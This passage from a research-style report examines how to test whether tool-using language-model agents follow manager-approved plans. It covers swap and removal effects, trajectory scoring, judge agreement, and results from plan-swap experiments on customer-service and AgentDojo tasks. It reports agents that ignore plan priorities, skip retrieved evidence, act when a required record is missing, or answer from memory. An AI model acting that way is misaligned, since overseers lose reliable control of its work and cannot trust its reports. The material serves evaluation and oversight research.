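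Researchers can instead ask the planner that wrote the approved plan for another one. To get varied plans from one model, Zhang and colleagues request several at a time with some randomness in the model's output, use a second program to group plans with similar meanings, and take the most typical plan from each group. For one puzzle, the options might include a brute-force search and a faster shortcut. Each plan reads naturally because the planner wrote all of it. But one may be longer, more cautious or more detailed than another, and any of these differences could affect the executor.

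Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, separate the two things that such comparisons measure. Their examples concern human readers. Machine-written texts that contain factual errors may also use inflammatory language, so comparing readers' reactions to texts with and without errors can mix the effects of both. The same reasoning applies to plans. Let *Y* be 1 if the executor opens the invoices first and 0 if it doesn't. Let I and L be the invoice and ledger routes, and let *w* be all the other wording in the plan. The *isolated effect* of the route is

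E[*Y*(I, *w*) − *Y*(L, *w*)],

where E means the average over the same range of wordings for both routes. The *natural effect* is

E[*Y*(I, *w*ᵢ)] − E[*Y*(L, *w*ₗ)],

where *w*ᵢ and *w*ₗ are the wordings that usually come with each route. Editing a phrase measures the isolated effect, at least for the one wording that the tester happened to use, and repeating the edit in several differently worded plans gives a better estimate. Comparing two whole plans from a planner measures something closer to the natural effect.

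It is difficult to correct for differences in wording statistically after the test. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains that a detailed numerical description of a text also reveals which version it is, so controlling for it leaves nothing to compare. A cruder description can miss differences that matter, so it is better to match the plans before the test.

A tester can use both methods, starting with edited phrases and then trying whole plans in several wordings. If the swap effect is about the same with both, the extra differences between whole plans probably aren't causing it. If the effect appears only with whole plans, the tester can't tell whether the route or the wording caused it.

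### The finished revenue plans

The original revenue plans differ too much in effort to be a fair pair. Suppose instead that the accounting database has two searches. One lists the invoices sent to customers in a given month, and the other lists the revenue entries in the ledger for that month. Each returns about twenty amounts, so a plan that uses one search is not much longer or more error-prone than a plan that uses the other.

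The invoice plan reads: "Get the revenue amounts from the customer invoices for April, May and June, one month at a time. Add them up with the calculator. Save the total as the quarter's revenue." The ledger plan replaces "customer invoices" with "ledger entries" and is otherwise identical. Each plan appears in the same part of the executor's input, with the same note saying that the manager has approved it.

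| Call | Under the invoice plan | Under the ledger plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List invoices, April | List ledger entries, April |
| 2 | List invoices, May | List ledger entries, May |
| 3 | List invoices, June | List ledger entries, June |
| 4 | Add the amounts | Add the amounts |
| 5 | Save the total | Save the total |

The plans share two of their eight distinct actions, so the action distance is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. They share no opening actions, so the first call shows which source the executor is using.

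Before the test, a script carries out both plans. Suppose it gets $1,240,000 from the invoices and $1,236,500 from the ledger. The tester traces the gap to a $3,500 refund, which the ledger subtracts and the list of invoices leaves out. If the tester had missed this, an executor could have had a good reason to prefer the ledger. The tester switches to a quarter without refunds and checks that no invoice sent in late June appears in the ledger under July. The script then gets the same total from both plans.

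Next, the tester runs the executor 100 times without a plan, and it goes to the ledger in 90 of those runs. The invoice plan therefore requires something the executor rarely does by default. The tester finalizes the two plans and prepares 200 test runs, 100 with each plan, in random order.

### The tasks that are left out

This procedure works only for tasks with more than one sensible route, and many tasks have only one. In *DetourBench*, the shortest routes through the 25 main tasks contain 314 removable steps, and removing them one at a time made the goal unreachable in 309 cases. This is partly because the developers deliberately made each piece of necessary evidence a requirement for finishing the task. Where no step has a substitute, it may still be possible to change the order of the steps. In at least one of these tasks, an agent can collect the evidence in several orders. But not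 every task allows an order swap. Li and colleagues needed tasks with two useful lookups that could come in either order, and they kept only 36 of the 97 tasks in one collection.

The remaining tasks are atypical. They tend to offer the same information in two places or include two steps that don't depend on each other, so the choice of route makes little difference to the result and an executor has little reason to resist either plan. A manager may care most about plans for tasks with only one acceptable route, such as getting a second signature before sending a payment. Reversing those steps would not produce a valid alternative, so a same-task swap can't test whether the executor follows that part of the plan.

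Testers can make more alternative plans possible by adding a second data source to a simulated environment, although this may make it less like the environment where the executor is actually used. They can instead swap in a plan for a similar task, which doesn't require a second way to do the original task but conflicts with the request.

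## How can one tell from the actions which plan was followed?

The simplest method is to check a single decision where the two plans call for different actions. In the revenue test, one plan searches the ledger first and the other searches the invoices first. The tester counts how often the executor makes each choice under each plan. If the plans differ in several places, the tester has to score the whole trajectory, which is easier to get wrong.

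### Counting a single decision

Call the ledger plan A and the invoice plan B. A run's outcome is A if the executor searches the ledger first, B if it searches the invoices first, and O (other) if it does anything else. Let p_A(plan B) be the share of runs under plan B that have outcome A, and so on for the other combinations. The swap effect and the removal effect are then

D_A = p_A(plan A) − p_A(plan B)

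R_A = p_A(plan A) − p_A(no plan).

In their September 2026 paper, Li and colleagues showed how the two are related. Adding and subtracting p_A(no plan) in the first line gives

D_A = R_A + G_A, where G_A = p_A(no plan) − p_A(plan B).

G_A is the amount by which plan B draws the executor away from A, compared with its default behavior. The three shares add up to 1 under every input, so p_A can be replaced by 1 − p_B − p_O. Doing this in G_A, and writing R_B for p_B(plan B) − p_B(no plan), gives a version that keeps track of the other outcomes:

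D_A = R_A + R_B + p_O(plan B) − p_O(no plan).

Here are invented counts for an executor that leans toward the ledger, with 100 runs for each input.

| Input | Ledger first (A) | Invoices first (B) | Other (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger plan | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Invoice plan | 10 | 84 | 6 |
| No plan | 80 | 12 | 8 |

The swap effect D_A is 90 − 10 = 80 percentage points. The removal effect R_A is 90 − 80 = 10 points, and G_A is the remaining 70. In the longer version, R_B is 84 − 12 = 72 and the correction for other outcomes is 6 − 8 = −2, so the sum is again 10 + 72 − 2 = 80.

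These counts illustrate the default trap. Removing the plan could not have had an effect larger than 20 points, because the executor already chose the ledger in 80 runs without a plan. The invoice plan could have a much larger effect, and it raised the invoice count by 72, while the ledger count fell by 70 and the "other" count by two.

These are differences between groups of runs. They don't show that 70 particular runs would have switched if the tester had changed their plan, because each run happens only once, under one input. The identity is also just arithmetic, so it holds whatever happens inside the model.

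### Why failed runs stay in the count

Li and colleagues sort runs into eight outcomes and keep all of them in the denominator when calculating rates. An executor can read A, read B, read both in one call, read something else, make an error, reply without calling a tool, attempt an action outside the permitted reads, or use up its ten responses.

Suppose another executor has trouble with the invoice search. Of 100 runs under the invoice plan, 30 reach the invoices, 10 go to the ledger, and 60 end in an error or a refusal. If the tester excludes the 60, the executor seems to follow the plan 75% of the time, but a manager who approves that plan will get what it describes only 30% of the time. Excluding runs also undoes the random assignment, because the plan affects which runs are excluded. The 40 that remain may come mostly from easy tasks, while the runs under the ledger plan still cover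 all the tasks.

In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, 97 of 2,160 runs ended with a reply and no tool call, and 88 of those were runs without a plan. Dropping the 97 runs would have excluded almost only runs from one side of the comparison.

Recording why each run failed is still useful. An executor that tries to search the invoices but mistypes the month was following the invoice plan up to that point, even though the run counts as neither A nor B. A high rate of such errors would suggest that the plan is too hard to carry out.

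### Separating the plan from chance

An executor that ignores plans might always behave like the bottom row of the table, choosing the ledger 80% of the time, the invoices 12% and something else 8%. If a tester runs it once under each plan, the two outcomes will differ about 34% of the time, since 1 − (0.80² + 0.12² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.34. A tester who counted every difference as a response to the plan would wrongly conclude that this executor often follows its plan.

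The tester therefore has to run identical inputs more than once. Li and colleagues define repeat disagreement as

N_k = Pr[Y(plan k) ≠ Y(plan k, repeated)],

where Y is the outcome of a run. It measures how often the executor's choice changes when nothing in its input has changed. Two models in their study had almost the same D_A on one group of tasks, but repeated runs under plan B disagreed about 6% of the time for one model and 18% for the other. An overseer would probably prefer the steadier one.

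Repeating each task also shows where a mixed result comes from. An executor that uses the ledger in 80% of all runs might be choosing afresh each time, or it might always use the ledger on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. In the second case, every repeat of a task gives the same result, and the tester should look for what distinguishes the two groups of tasks.

The final results of long tasks can also vary a great deal. Liu and colleagues ran their programming agents three times under the same standard plan and found statistically significant differences in which bugs the agents fixed. To check their other findings, they kept only the bugs with the same result in all three runs. This excluded between 96 and 210 of the 497 bugs, depending on the model.

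More repeats can't make up for having few tasks. Suppose a tester runs 20 tasks ten times each, and the executor always uses the ledger in half of the tasks and never in the other half. Treating the 200 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 7 points on either side of 50%. But the repeats add no information about how the executor would behave on a new task, so there are only 20 independent observations, and the interval should be about 22 points on either side.

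A *bootstrap* that resamples whole tasks avoids this mistake. A program draws 20 tasks at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every run of each task it draws, under every plan, and recalculates the swap effect. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Tasks can be related to one another too. The 96 retail tasks in Li and colleagues' main experiment came from 44 customers, and tasks for the same customer share records, so the program resampled whole customers. Another group of tasks used only four simulated environments, and for these the researchers gave no intervals and described the results as applying to those four. They also warn against reading too much into the zero-width intervals they got in five comparisons. Those intervals had no width because every task had given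 the same result, and resampling can't add variation that the sample lacks.

### Scoring a whole trajectory

For longer plans, Liu and colleagues turn each trajectory into a string of letters. Their standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code (N), reproduce the bug (R), patch it (P) and validate the patch (V). A program labels each action with the letter of its phase, or with another label if it belongs to no phase. The plan compliance score combines three measures. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, *m* the number of phases, and *T* the set of labels that occur in the trajectory.

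- Phase compliance is |Φ ∩ *T*| / |Φ|, the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out.
- Order compliance is LIS(*i*₁, …, *i*ₘ) / *m*. Here *i*ₖ is the step at which the plan's *k*th phase first appears, and LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the largest set of these numbers that already rises in the plan's order.
- Phase fidelity is |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *T*|, which falls when the agent does kinds of things that the plan doesn't mention.

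The overall score is their geometric mean, the cube root of the three multiplied together. It equals 1 for perfect compliance.

In one trajectory, phases N, R, P and V first appeared at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, which covers three of the four phases, so order compliance is 3/4. Only first appearances count, so the agent can return to an earlier phase without penalty.

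Skipping a phase lowers both phase compliance and order compliance, so an agent that only navigates and patches gets 0.5 on each and 1 on fidelity, or about 0.63 overall. Fidelity counts the kinds of action an agent takes, not how often it takes them, so an agent that runs the project's existing tests once, outside the plan, gets the same 4/5 as one that runs them a hundred times.

The bigger problem is that when the tester swaps the plan, an agent can score high while still following the old one. Suppose the new plan is to navigate, patch, reproduce and validate, but the agent still reproduces the bug before patching, as it did under the old plan. It carries out all four phases, so phase compliance is 1, and it does nothing else, so fidelity is 1. In the order of the new plan, the phases first appear in positions 1, 3, 2 and 4. The longest increasing subsequence has length 3, so order compliance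 is 0.75. The overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

The agent ignored the only thing that changed, yet its score of 0.91 suggests good compliance. An agent in Liu and colleagues' study behaved much like this, with an order score of about 0.75. The researchers identified the behavior, which the average score alone would not have revealed, by looking at how the agent's trajectories moved from phase to phase.

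### Scoring against both plans

The remedy is to score every trajectory against both plans, including the one the agent never saw. Let A now be the standard plan and B the reordered one, and let *S*(*τ*, A) be the compliance score of trajectory *τ* against plan A. The margin

*M*(*τ*) = *S*(*τ*, A) − *S*(*τ*, B)

is positive if the trajectory fits plan A better and negative if it fits plan B better. The effect of the swap on the scores is

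Δ = (average *M* of runs given plan A) − (average *M* of runs given plan B).

| Order of the agent's work | Score against the standard plan | Score against the reordered plan | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate | 0.91 | 1 | −0.09 |

An agent that always reproduces first has a margin of 0.09 under both plans, so Δ = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. An agent that follows whichever plan it receives has a margin of 0.09 under the standard plan and −0.09 under the reordered one, so Δ = 0.09 − (−0.09) = 0.18. This is the largest possible Δ for this pair of plans, so dividing Δ by 0.18 gives a scale on which 0 means no response to the change of plan and 1 means a complete response.

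Suppose an agent follows the standard plan every time but follows the reordered plan in only 40 of 100 runs. Its average score against the reordered plan is about 0.95, which most reviewers would accept, but its score on the new scale is 0.4.

The same calculation detects an executor whose usual actions match both plans equally well. In the revenue task, an executor that always opens both the ledger and the invoices before adding up the total scores 0.91 against either plan, so the margin is zero under both plans and Δ is also zero.

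Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, take a different approach and write a procedure as a list of rules, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation." Each rule has a weight, and the score is

*C* = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules).

Two alternative plans usually share most of their rules, so an executor that ignored the swap could get a high score here too. But the tester chooses the weights, and can easily give weight only to the rules on which the plans disagree. For the two programming plans, this leaves only the rule about whether reproducing or patching comes first, so the tester might as well count that decision directly. A whole-trajectory score is worth the extra complication when the plans differ in many places, or when the tester wants to know how long a plan's influence lasts.

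### Who labels the actions

All of these measures depend on correct labels. Some labels come from fixed rules. In Li and colleagues' airline tasks, a flight search counts as the one specified in the plan only if the origin, destination and date all match. Such a rule takes little compute and gives the same answer every time.

A rule can still be wrong for a particular swap. Liu and colleagues describe a default rule that counts a new test as reproduction if the agent writes it before changing any of the application's code, and as validation if the agent writes it afterwards. That makes sense for the standard plan, but with the reordered plan it would make obedience almost impossible to detect. An agent that patched first and then wrote a test to reproduce the bug would get credit only for validation, and would score about 0.83 against either plan. An agent that ignored the new order would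 score 0.91. If a swap changes the order of the steps, the labels can't depend on that order. A tester could instead count a test as reproduction if it fails on the original code, regardless of when the agent wrote it.

Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the three sets of labels were nearly identical. But all of those actions came from runs under the standard plan, so the check gives little evidence that the program labels actions correctly under the reordered plan.

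Researchers use language models to judge questions that are hard to reduce to a rule. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), Jia, Huang and colleagues built a set of judges for an agent's goals, plans and actions. Their plan adherence judge rates how closely the actions in a trajectory match the stated plan, from 0 to 3, regardless of the plan's quality. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a judge decides whether each step on a website achieved its intended result. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge makes many separate decisions to assess an agent's process and its finished work.

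Raw agreement between a judge and a person can be misleading. If both approve 90% of trajectories at random, they will agree 82% of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this. With *a* as the observed agreement and *e* as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Labels from | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (Liu and colleagues) | Two people, 320 actions | κ = 0.99 |
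| Rules (Li and colleagues) | A second model, 223 decisions | 217 matched at first, 220 after a closer review |
| Plan adherence judge (Jia and colleagues) | Human ratings, 59 trajectories | 86.4% with the four ratings merged into three |
| Step judge (*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*) | The researchers, 50 steps | 82% |
| Process and completion judge (*SkillForgeBench*) | Human decisions, 941 items | 96%, κ about 0.90 |

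The rows can't be ranked against each other because their tasks and questions differ. In the second row, the checking model had also helped prepare the plans, and its agreement doesn't show that a person would have agreed.

Jia and colleagues' judge was fairly consistent when they ran it five times on the same trajectories (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.827). It was less reliable at finding specific departures from the plan. It caught 89% of those human annotators had marked, but only about half of the problems it flagged matched a marked one. The researchers note that some of the others were real errors the annotators had missed. Liu and colleagues are more skeptical of model scoring in general, calling it costly and potentially unstable.

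Judges do best with narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that models and people agreed strongly on questions such as which files an agent read. They agreed less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, a judgment that requires tracking every action in a long log. So it is better to ask a judge whether the executor's first search went to the ledger than whether the executor followed the plan.

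*BabelJudge* (2026) lists two other weaknesses to test for. A judge may rate the longer of two trajectories higher even if the extra steps add nothing, and it may fail to detect that an agent has passed the wrong value to a tool. Missing a wrong value would be serious in a swap where the plans use the same tool and differ only in what they use it to fetch.

A judge that knows which plan the executor received may also be too ready to conclude that the executor followed it. To guard against this, the tester can show the judge both plans in random order and ask which fits the trajectory better, without saying which one the executor received. When Li and colleagues had a model review their full-length runs for rule violations, they similarly hid the plan text, the executor's identity and the experimental condition from it.

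Zhao and colleagues used a judge because the difference they cared about was inside the code. They present each program to the judge as a student's answer and warn that a student asked for quicksort may hand in bubble sort. The judge analyzes the program, then answers yes or no. They describe this as a sanity check, and their main results don't include how often the judge agreed with human readers, so it is hard to know how many programs it wrongly rejected.

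For some pairs of methods, a tester can replace the judge with a measurement. On a shuffled list of 1,000 items, bubble sort makes close to 500,000 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 10,000. Counting comparisons would show which of the two the executor wrote, but it wouldn't distinguish bubble sort from some other slow method.

### Whether the new steps affect the answer

An executor can carry out the steps of its plan and then ignore what it found. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent trying to identify a chemical compound. The agent retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the correct one, never consulted the list, and guessed. Its tool calls would have matched a plan that included retrieving the list.

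Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, located this kind of failure without a judge. Their agents answered multiple-choice questions using a geochemistry simulator that always gives the same output for the same input. The researchers reran all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and checked, for each numerical answer, whether the agent had computed the right value, whether that value appeared in anything the agent read and, if so, whether the agent chose it.

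The agents often made mistakes when choosing the final answer. When the simulator saved its report to a file, GPT-5.2 did not open the report in about 60% of runs, and it usually read a second file it had set up itself. In one GPT-5.1 run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated this to 2.750 and picked the wrong option. GPT-5.2 chose the right answer in 82% of runs where it had seen the right value. Telling it to answer from the report raised this to 99%, while telling it to round correctly made no difference.

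For the revenue plans, a tester can check that the amounts from the ledger went into the calculator and that the saved figure is the calculator's total. A similar but more general rule from Elkoussy and Perez requires every name and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. An agent that answers without looking anything up breaks this rule, even if its answer is right.

In a plan swap test, matching the final figure to a source doesn't show which plan the model followed, because the tester deliberately chose records in which the ledger and the invoices give the same total. The correct total could have come from either source or from the model's memory. The tester can do extra runs with altered records to find out which.

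| Change to the records | Figure under the ledger plan | Figure under the invoice plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger total raised by $1,000 | Should rise by $1,000 | Should stay the same |
| Invoice total raised by $1,000 | Should stay the same | Should rise by $1,000 |

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) used a similar method on agents that analyze biological data. Reversing the data reversed the correct answer, but on ten tasks about genes, the agents' answers followed the reversed data in only 58% of runs. When the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, the share rose to 93%. The agents could evidently analyze the data, but they often answered from what they already knew about the genes instead. A model might likewise remember a real company's revenue, so a tester should invent a company for the revenue task.

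Another option is to remove a record. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and left the request and the tools unchanged. Three agents still acted in 47% to 54% of the runs they completed. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record. According to the study, such a call doesn't prove the agent had noticed that the record was missing before it acted. Even so, a tester who looked only for the call would have marked that step of the plan as done.

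An executor can also use a result that it didn't need. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a judge recorded whether each tool result was new to the model, whether it was reliable, and whether the model used it in its answer. Many of the results that counted as real contributions came from problems the model could also solve without tools. This is not a failure to follow the plan, because the manager who asked for the invoices wants a figure that comes from them, even if the executor could have produced the same figure another way.

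The tester should keep the runs with altered records apart from the main comparison, because the two plans no longer lead to the same result. An executor that opens both sources in these runs will find they disagree. If it stops and reports the mismatch, it has departed from the plan, but in a way most managers would welcome.

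## Do tool-using language models follow a swapped priority?

In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong swapped the priority in a plan, meaning which of two useful records the executor should look up first. On customer-service tasks, the executors usually switched to whichever record the new plan put first, even though they strongly favored one record when they had no plan. They switched less reliably on office tasks, where one executor often looked up something else. The experiments score only the first of the two lookups, so they show much less about whether an executor would follow a whole plan.

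### The tasks, the plans and the executors

The customer-service tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-Bench. Its agents use a company's database to help simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Li and colleagues used 96 of the 115 retail tasks and 28 of the 50 airline tasks. They added 36 office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated travel, Slack, workspace and banking tools.

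Every retained task needs two lookups that can come in either order. In one retail task, a customer wants to cancel one order and change the address and items on another. Plan A starts with the order to be changed, and plan B starts with the order to be cancelled. In an airline task, plan A starts with the outbound flight from Houston to San Francisco, and plan B starts with the return flight. The executor has to do both lookups anyway, so following the priority adds no work.

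All runs of a task began from the same point, where the executor received a message with the instruction to continue helping the customer. In the runs with a plan, the message also contained the plan. The executor could then make one tool call at a time until it looked up one of the two records or the run ended another way.

Each pair of plans came in two wordings. For each wording, Li and colleagues ran each executor twice with plan A, twice with plan B and once with no plan, so each executor had ten runs per task. With 160 tasks and two executors, the main study has 3,200 runs.

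The two executors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4-mini (Luna and Mini from here on), neither of which is a flagship model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the "fast and affordable" member of a family of three. Later experiments added Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash models are the smallest versions of Gemini, according to Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The results therefore come from models a company might choose to keep costs down, and larger models could behave differently.

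### What the swap changed

The table shows how often each executor looked up record A first, with the swap and removal effects in percentage points. (Plan B's removal effect counts choices of record B, and all the effects use unrounded shares.)

| Tasks and executor | A under plan A | A with no plan | A under plan B | Swap effect | Removal effect, plan A | Removal effect, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
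| Retail, Luna | 90.9% | 84.9% | 0.3% | 90.6 | 6.0 | 91.4 |
| Retail, Mini | 81.3% | 75.5% | 4.4% | 76.8 | 5.7 | 76.3 |
| Airline, Luna | 99.1% | 89.3% | 0% | 99.1 | 9.8 | 100 |
| Airline, Mini | 95.5% | 71.4% | 2.7% | 92.9 | 24.1 | 92.0 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 85.4% | 66.7% | 18.1% | 67.4 | 18.8 | 48.6 |
| AgentDojo, Mini | 87.5% | 66.7% | 18.8% | 68.8 | 20.8 | 57.6 |

In the first row, Luna chose record A in 163 of 192 retail runs without a plan. With plan A, it chose A in 349 of 384 runs, an increase of 6 percentage points. With plan B, it chose A in one of 384 runs. This is the default trap in real data, since Luna mostly chose A anyway and deleting plan A would have suggested that it barely used its plan. Deleting plan B would have lowered the rate at which it chose B by 91 percentage points.

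Because four pairs of retail tasks were exact duplicates and some customers appear in several tasks, Li and colleagues recalculated the results with different weights. The gap remained: under every weighting, and for both executors, the swap effect exceeded plan A's removal effect by at least 40 points.

Plan A also influenced Luna in a way that these figures don't measure. With plan A in the retail example, Luna found the customer by email, opened the customer's profile and then opened the order that the plan put first. Without a plan, it opened the same order but skipped the profile. It also skipped the profile without a plan in the airline example. The removal effect is still zero in both cases because it measures only the choice between A and B.

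Mini's lower swap effect on the retail tasks is mostly due to runs that reached neither record. When given plan A, Mini looked up B first in only 2.3% of runs, but in another 16.4% it did something other than choose A or B alone. An overseer would want to know about those runs, but they are not evidence that Mini preferred its own order to the plan's.

Scoring the first relevant lookup may make the test easy, because executors have read the plan only a few actions earlier. This is a concern partly because *Plans Fade Fast* found that a plan's effect inside a Llama model faded rapidly, although the effect grew over time in the paper's smaller exploratory test of Qwen3. In the two customer-service examples, Luna made two preparatory calls before the scored lookup, so the plan's influence lasted at least that long.

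Another complication is that Luna helped write the plans for this study, and Li and colleagues used AI assistance to select and correct them. An executor might follow a plan more reliably if it would have phrased the plan the same way. Mini's results count somewhat against that explanation, as do Gemini's in the later experiments. Mini wrote the plans for those experiments and reviewed them in a separate call, but Gemini followed them at least as reliably as the two OpenAI models did on the customer-service tasks.

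### Where the executors kept to their own order

On AgentDojo, both executors still chose record A in about 18% of runs when given plan B. One of these tasks shows how an executor can fail a swap test completely.

A user wants to book the highest-rated hotel in Paris under a given price. Plan A begins, "The investigation of ratings for the listed Paris hotels comes first." Plan B is the same except that it puts prices first. Li and colleagues describe Luna's five runs with this wording, two under each plan and one without a plan. In all five, Luna first looked up the prices of the same four hotels.

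Luna would have had a perfect record if the tester had used only plan B. The runs with plan A show that the priority sentence made no difference in these runs. The rest of the plan, identical in both versions, may help explain why. It asks for the highest-rated hotel below a price limit, and an executor could reasonably check prices first to rule out the expensive hotels. Luna's tool calls can't show whether it overruled the priority for that reason or ignored it.

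A few other AgentDojo runs failed for more ordinary reasons. Twice under plan B, Mini tried to get reviews by giving hotel names to a restaurant tool. In a banking run without a plan, it tried to update the user's information before making either lookup, and the test program stopped it.

The AgentDojo results also cover a narrow range of work, because some of its environments had few tasks with two suitable lookups.

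| AgentDojo environment | Tasks kept | Tasks available |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 19 | 20 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 |
| Workspace | 4 | 40 |
| Banking | 2 | 16 |

More than half of the tasks they kept are about travel, and the four workspace tasks can't support any general claim about office work.

Luna's swap effect on AgentDojo was above 90 points in two later experiments, which used new plans and fewer tasks. Some of the shortfall in the main study may therefore have come from its plans or tasks rather than a general tendency not to follow priorities in this setting.

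### Reversing the list of records

Li and colleagues suspected that the order of the records had a lot to do with the executors' preference for record A in the main study. When an executor opens a customer's account, the database returns a list of orders or reservations, and an executor with no other guidance might start at the top.

They tested this with 20 retail and 20 airline tasks. A program first identified the customer and opened the account, so every run began with the list already in the executor's context. In half of the runs, the program reversed the list and changed nothing else. If the executor reopened the account in one of these runs, it got the same reversed list. Luna, Mini and Gemini each did every task three times for each combination of list order and plan (A, B or none), for 2,160 runs in total.

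| Tasks and executor | Change in choice of A with no plan when the list is reversed | Swap effect, original list | Swap effect, reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 96.7 points | 100 | 100 |
| Retail, Mini | 63.3 points | 100 | 100 |
| Retail, Gemini | 81.7 points | 100 | 100 |
| Airline, Luna | 80.0 points | 100 | 100 |
| Airline, Mini | 63.3 points | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Airline, Gemini | 98.3 points | 100 | 100 |

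Reversing the list changed the executors' default choices by 63 to 98 points, but the swap effects stayed between 97 and 100. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the changes in default choices, because even the most uncertain one, Mini's on the airline tasks, has a 95% interval from 44 to 82 points.

In Gemini's airline results, the outcome of a removal test would have depended on the order of the list. Without a plan, Gemini chose A 98.3 points more often with the original list than with the reversed one, so it must have chosen A in at least 98.3% of runs with the original list and at most 1.7% with the reversed one. Its swap effect was 100 points, which means it always chose A under plan A and never under plan B. Removing plan A would therefore have changed its choice by at most 1.7 points with the original list and at least 98.3 points with the reversed one. A tester could have concluded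 that the plan hardly mattered or that it decided everything, depending only on how the database sorted its records.

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose one tool from each set of five interchangeable tools. When a model had no strong preference for a particular tool, its choice depended more on the order of the list.

In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), Mini chose the first of two identically described tools about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the second. With another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, the effect of order disappeared when one of the tools didn't cover the language or region in the request. A priority in a plan may similarly give the executor a reason to choose that outweighs the order of the list.

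Larger executors might have steadier defaults. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was strongest in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that larger size and step-by-step reasoning reduced it considerably. But Luna, Mini and Gemini all used medium reasoning in this experiment, which evidently wasn't enough to remove the effect. A tester should note the order in which the executor sees the records and vary it between runs, especially before drawing conclusions from runs without a plan.

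### Following a plan or obeying one sentence

Besides the priority, the plans in these experiments cover preparation, company policy and the remaining work, and that text stays the same when the priority changes. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues tested how much of the effect came from the priority sentence alone.

The experiment used 60 starting points, 20 each from the retail, airline and AgentDojo tasks. Each executor worked under six conditions: plan A in full, plan B in full, only A's priority sentence, only B's priority sentence, the shared text with a neutral reminder instead of a priority, and no plan. With three executors and three repeats, there were 3,240 runs.

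| Tasks and executor | Swap effect, full plans | Swap effect, priority sentences alone |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 86.7 | 91.7 |
| Retail, Mini | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Retail, Gemini | 98.3 | 100 |
| Airline, Luna | 98.3 | 88.3 |
| Airline, Mini | 96.7 | 88.3 |
| Airline, Gemini | 100 | 100 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| AgentDojo, Mini | 86.7 | 95.0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini | 35.0 | 25.0 |

One sentence was often as effective as the whole plan. The sentence did slightly better on the retail tasks for all three executors, while the full plan did better on the airline tasks for Luna and Mini. The 95% intervals for all six customer-service differences include zero, but several are wide, so the sentence and the plan may not be equally effective. For Mini on the airline tasks, the full plan could plausibly be from 2 points worse to 22 points better.

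These figures count choices of record A, and counting choices of record B instead gives one clearer difference. On the retail tasks, Mini's swap effect was 80 points with the full plans and 90 with the sentences alone, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. The extra text in the full plans may have made Mini follow the priority less often. The difference could also be due to chance, since Li and colleagues made many such comparisons and did not adjust their intervals for this.

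An executor that obeyed only the priority sentence would get nearly the same score in the main study, so the large swap effects there don't show that the executors followed the rest of the plan.

OpenAI wants its models to respond to explicit instructions in roughly this way. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes default behaviors as "overridable starting points" for cases where a developer or user hasn't stated a preference. Opening the first record in a list fits that description well, and a sentence asking for the other record is a stated preference. On this view, the experiment shows ordinary instruction-following, which is useful but a smaller ability than carrying out a plan.

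Text can also redirect an agent without being an instruction. Wang added praise, such as "world-class," to the description of one of two tools, and the share of runs in which Mini chose that tool rose by 43 points. Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, studied preset options and suggestions. So an executor might open a record because the plan has authority over its work, or because the plan has just drawn attention to that record. A tester could try to separate these explanations by putting the same sentence somewhere with no authority, such as an old note in the customer's file. If the executor switched just as often, the switching would not depend on the sentence being in an approved plan. Li and colleagues did not include this condition.

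Control through a single sentence is still somewhat useful to a manager. If the approved plan puts the cancellation first, these executors will usually open that order first, and the manager doesn't need to know whether the rest of the text influenced them. But the manager approved the rest of the plan too, and a study by Oota and colleagues, which involved no swaps, suggests that longer sequences are much harder to follow. On a set of web-browsing tasks, an agent running DeepSeek-V4 carried out all the checkable steps in order in 73% of runs with the shortest plans, but in only 6% of runs with plans of more than ten steps.

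### When the executors finished the task

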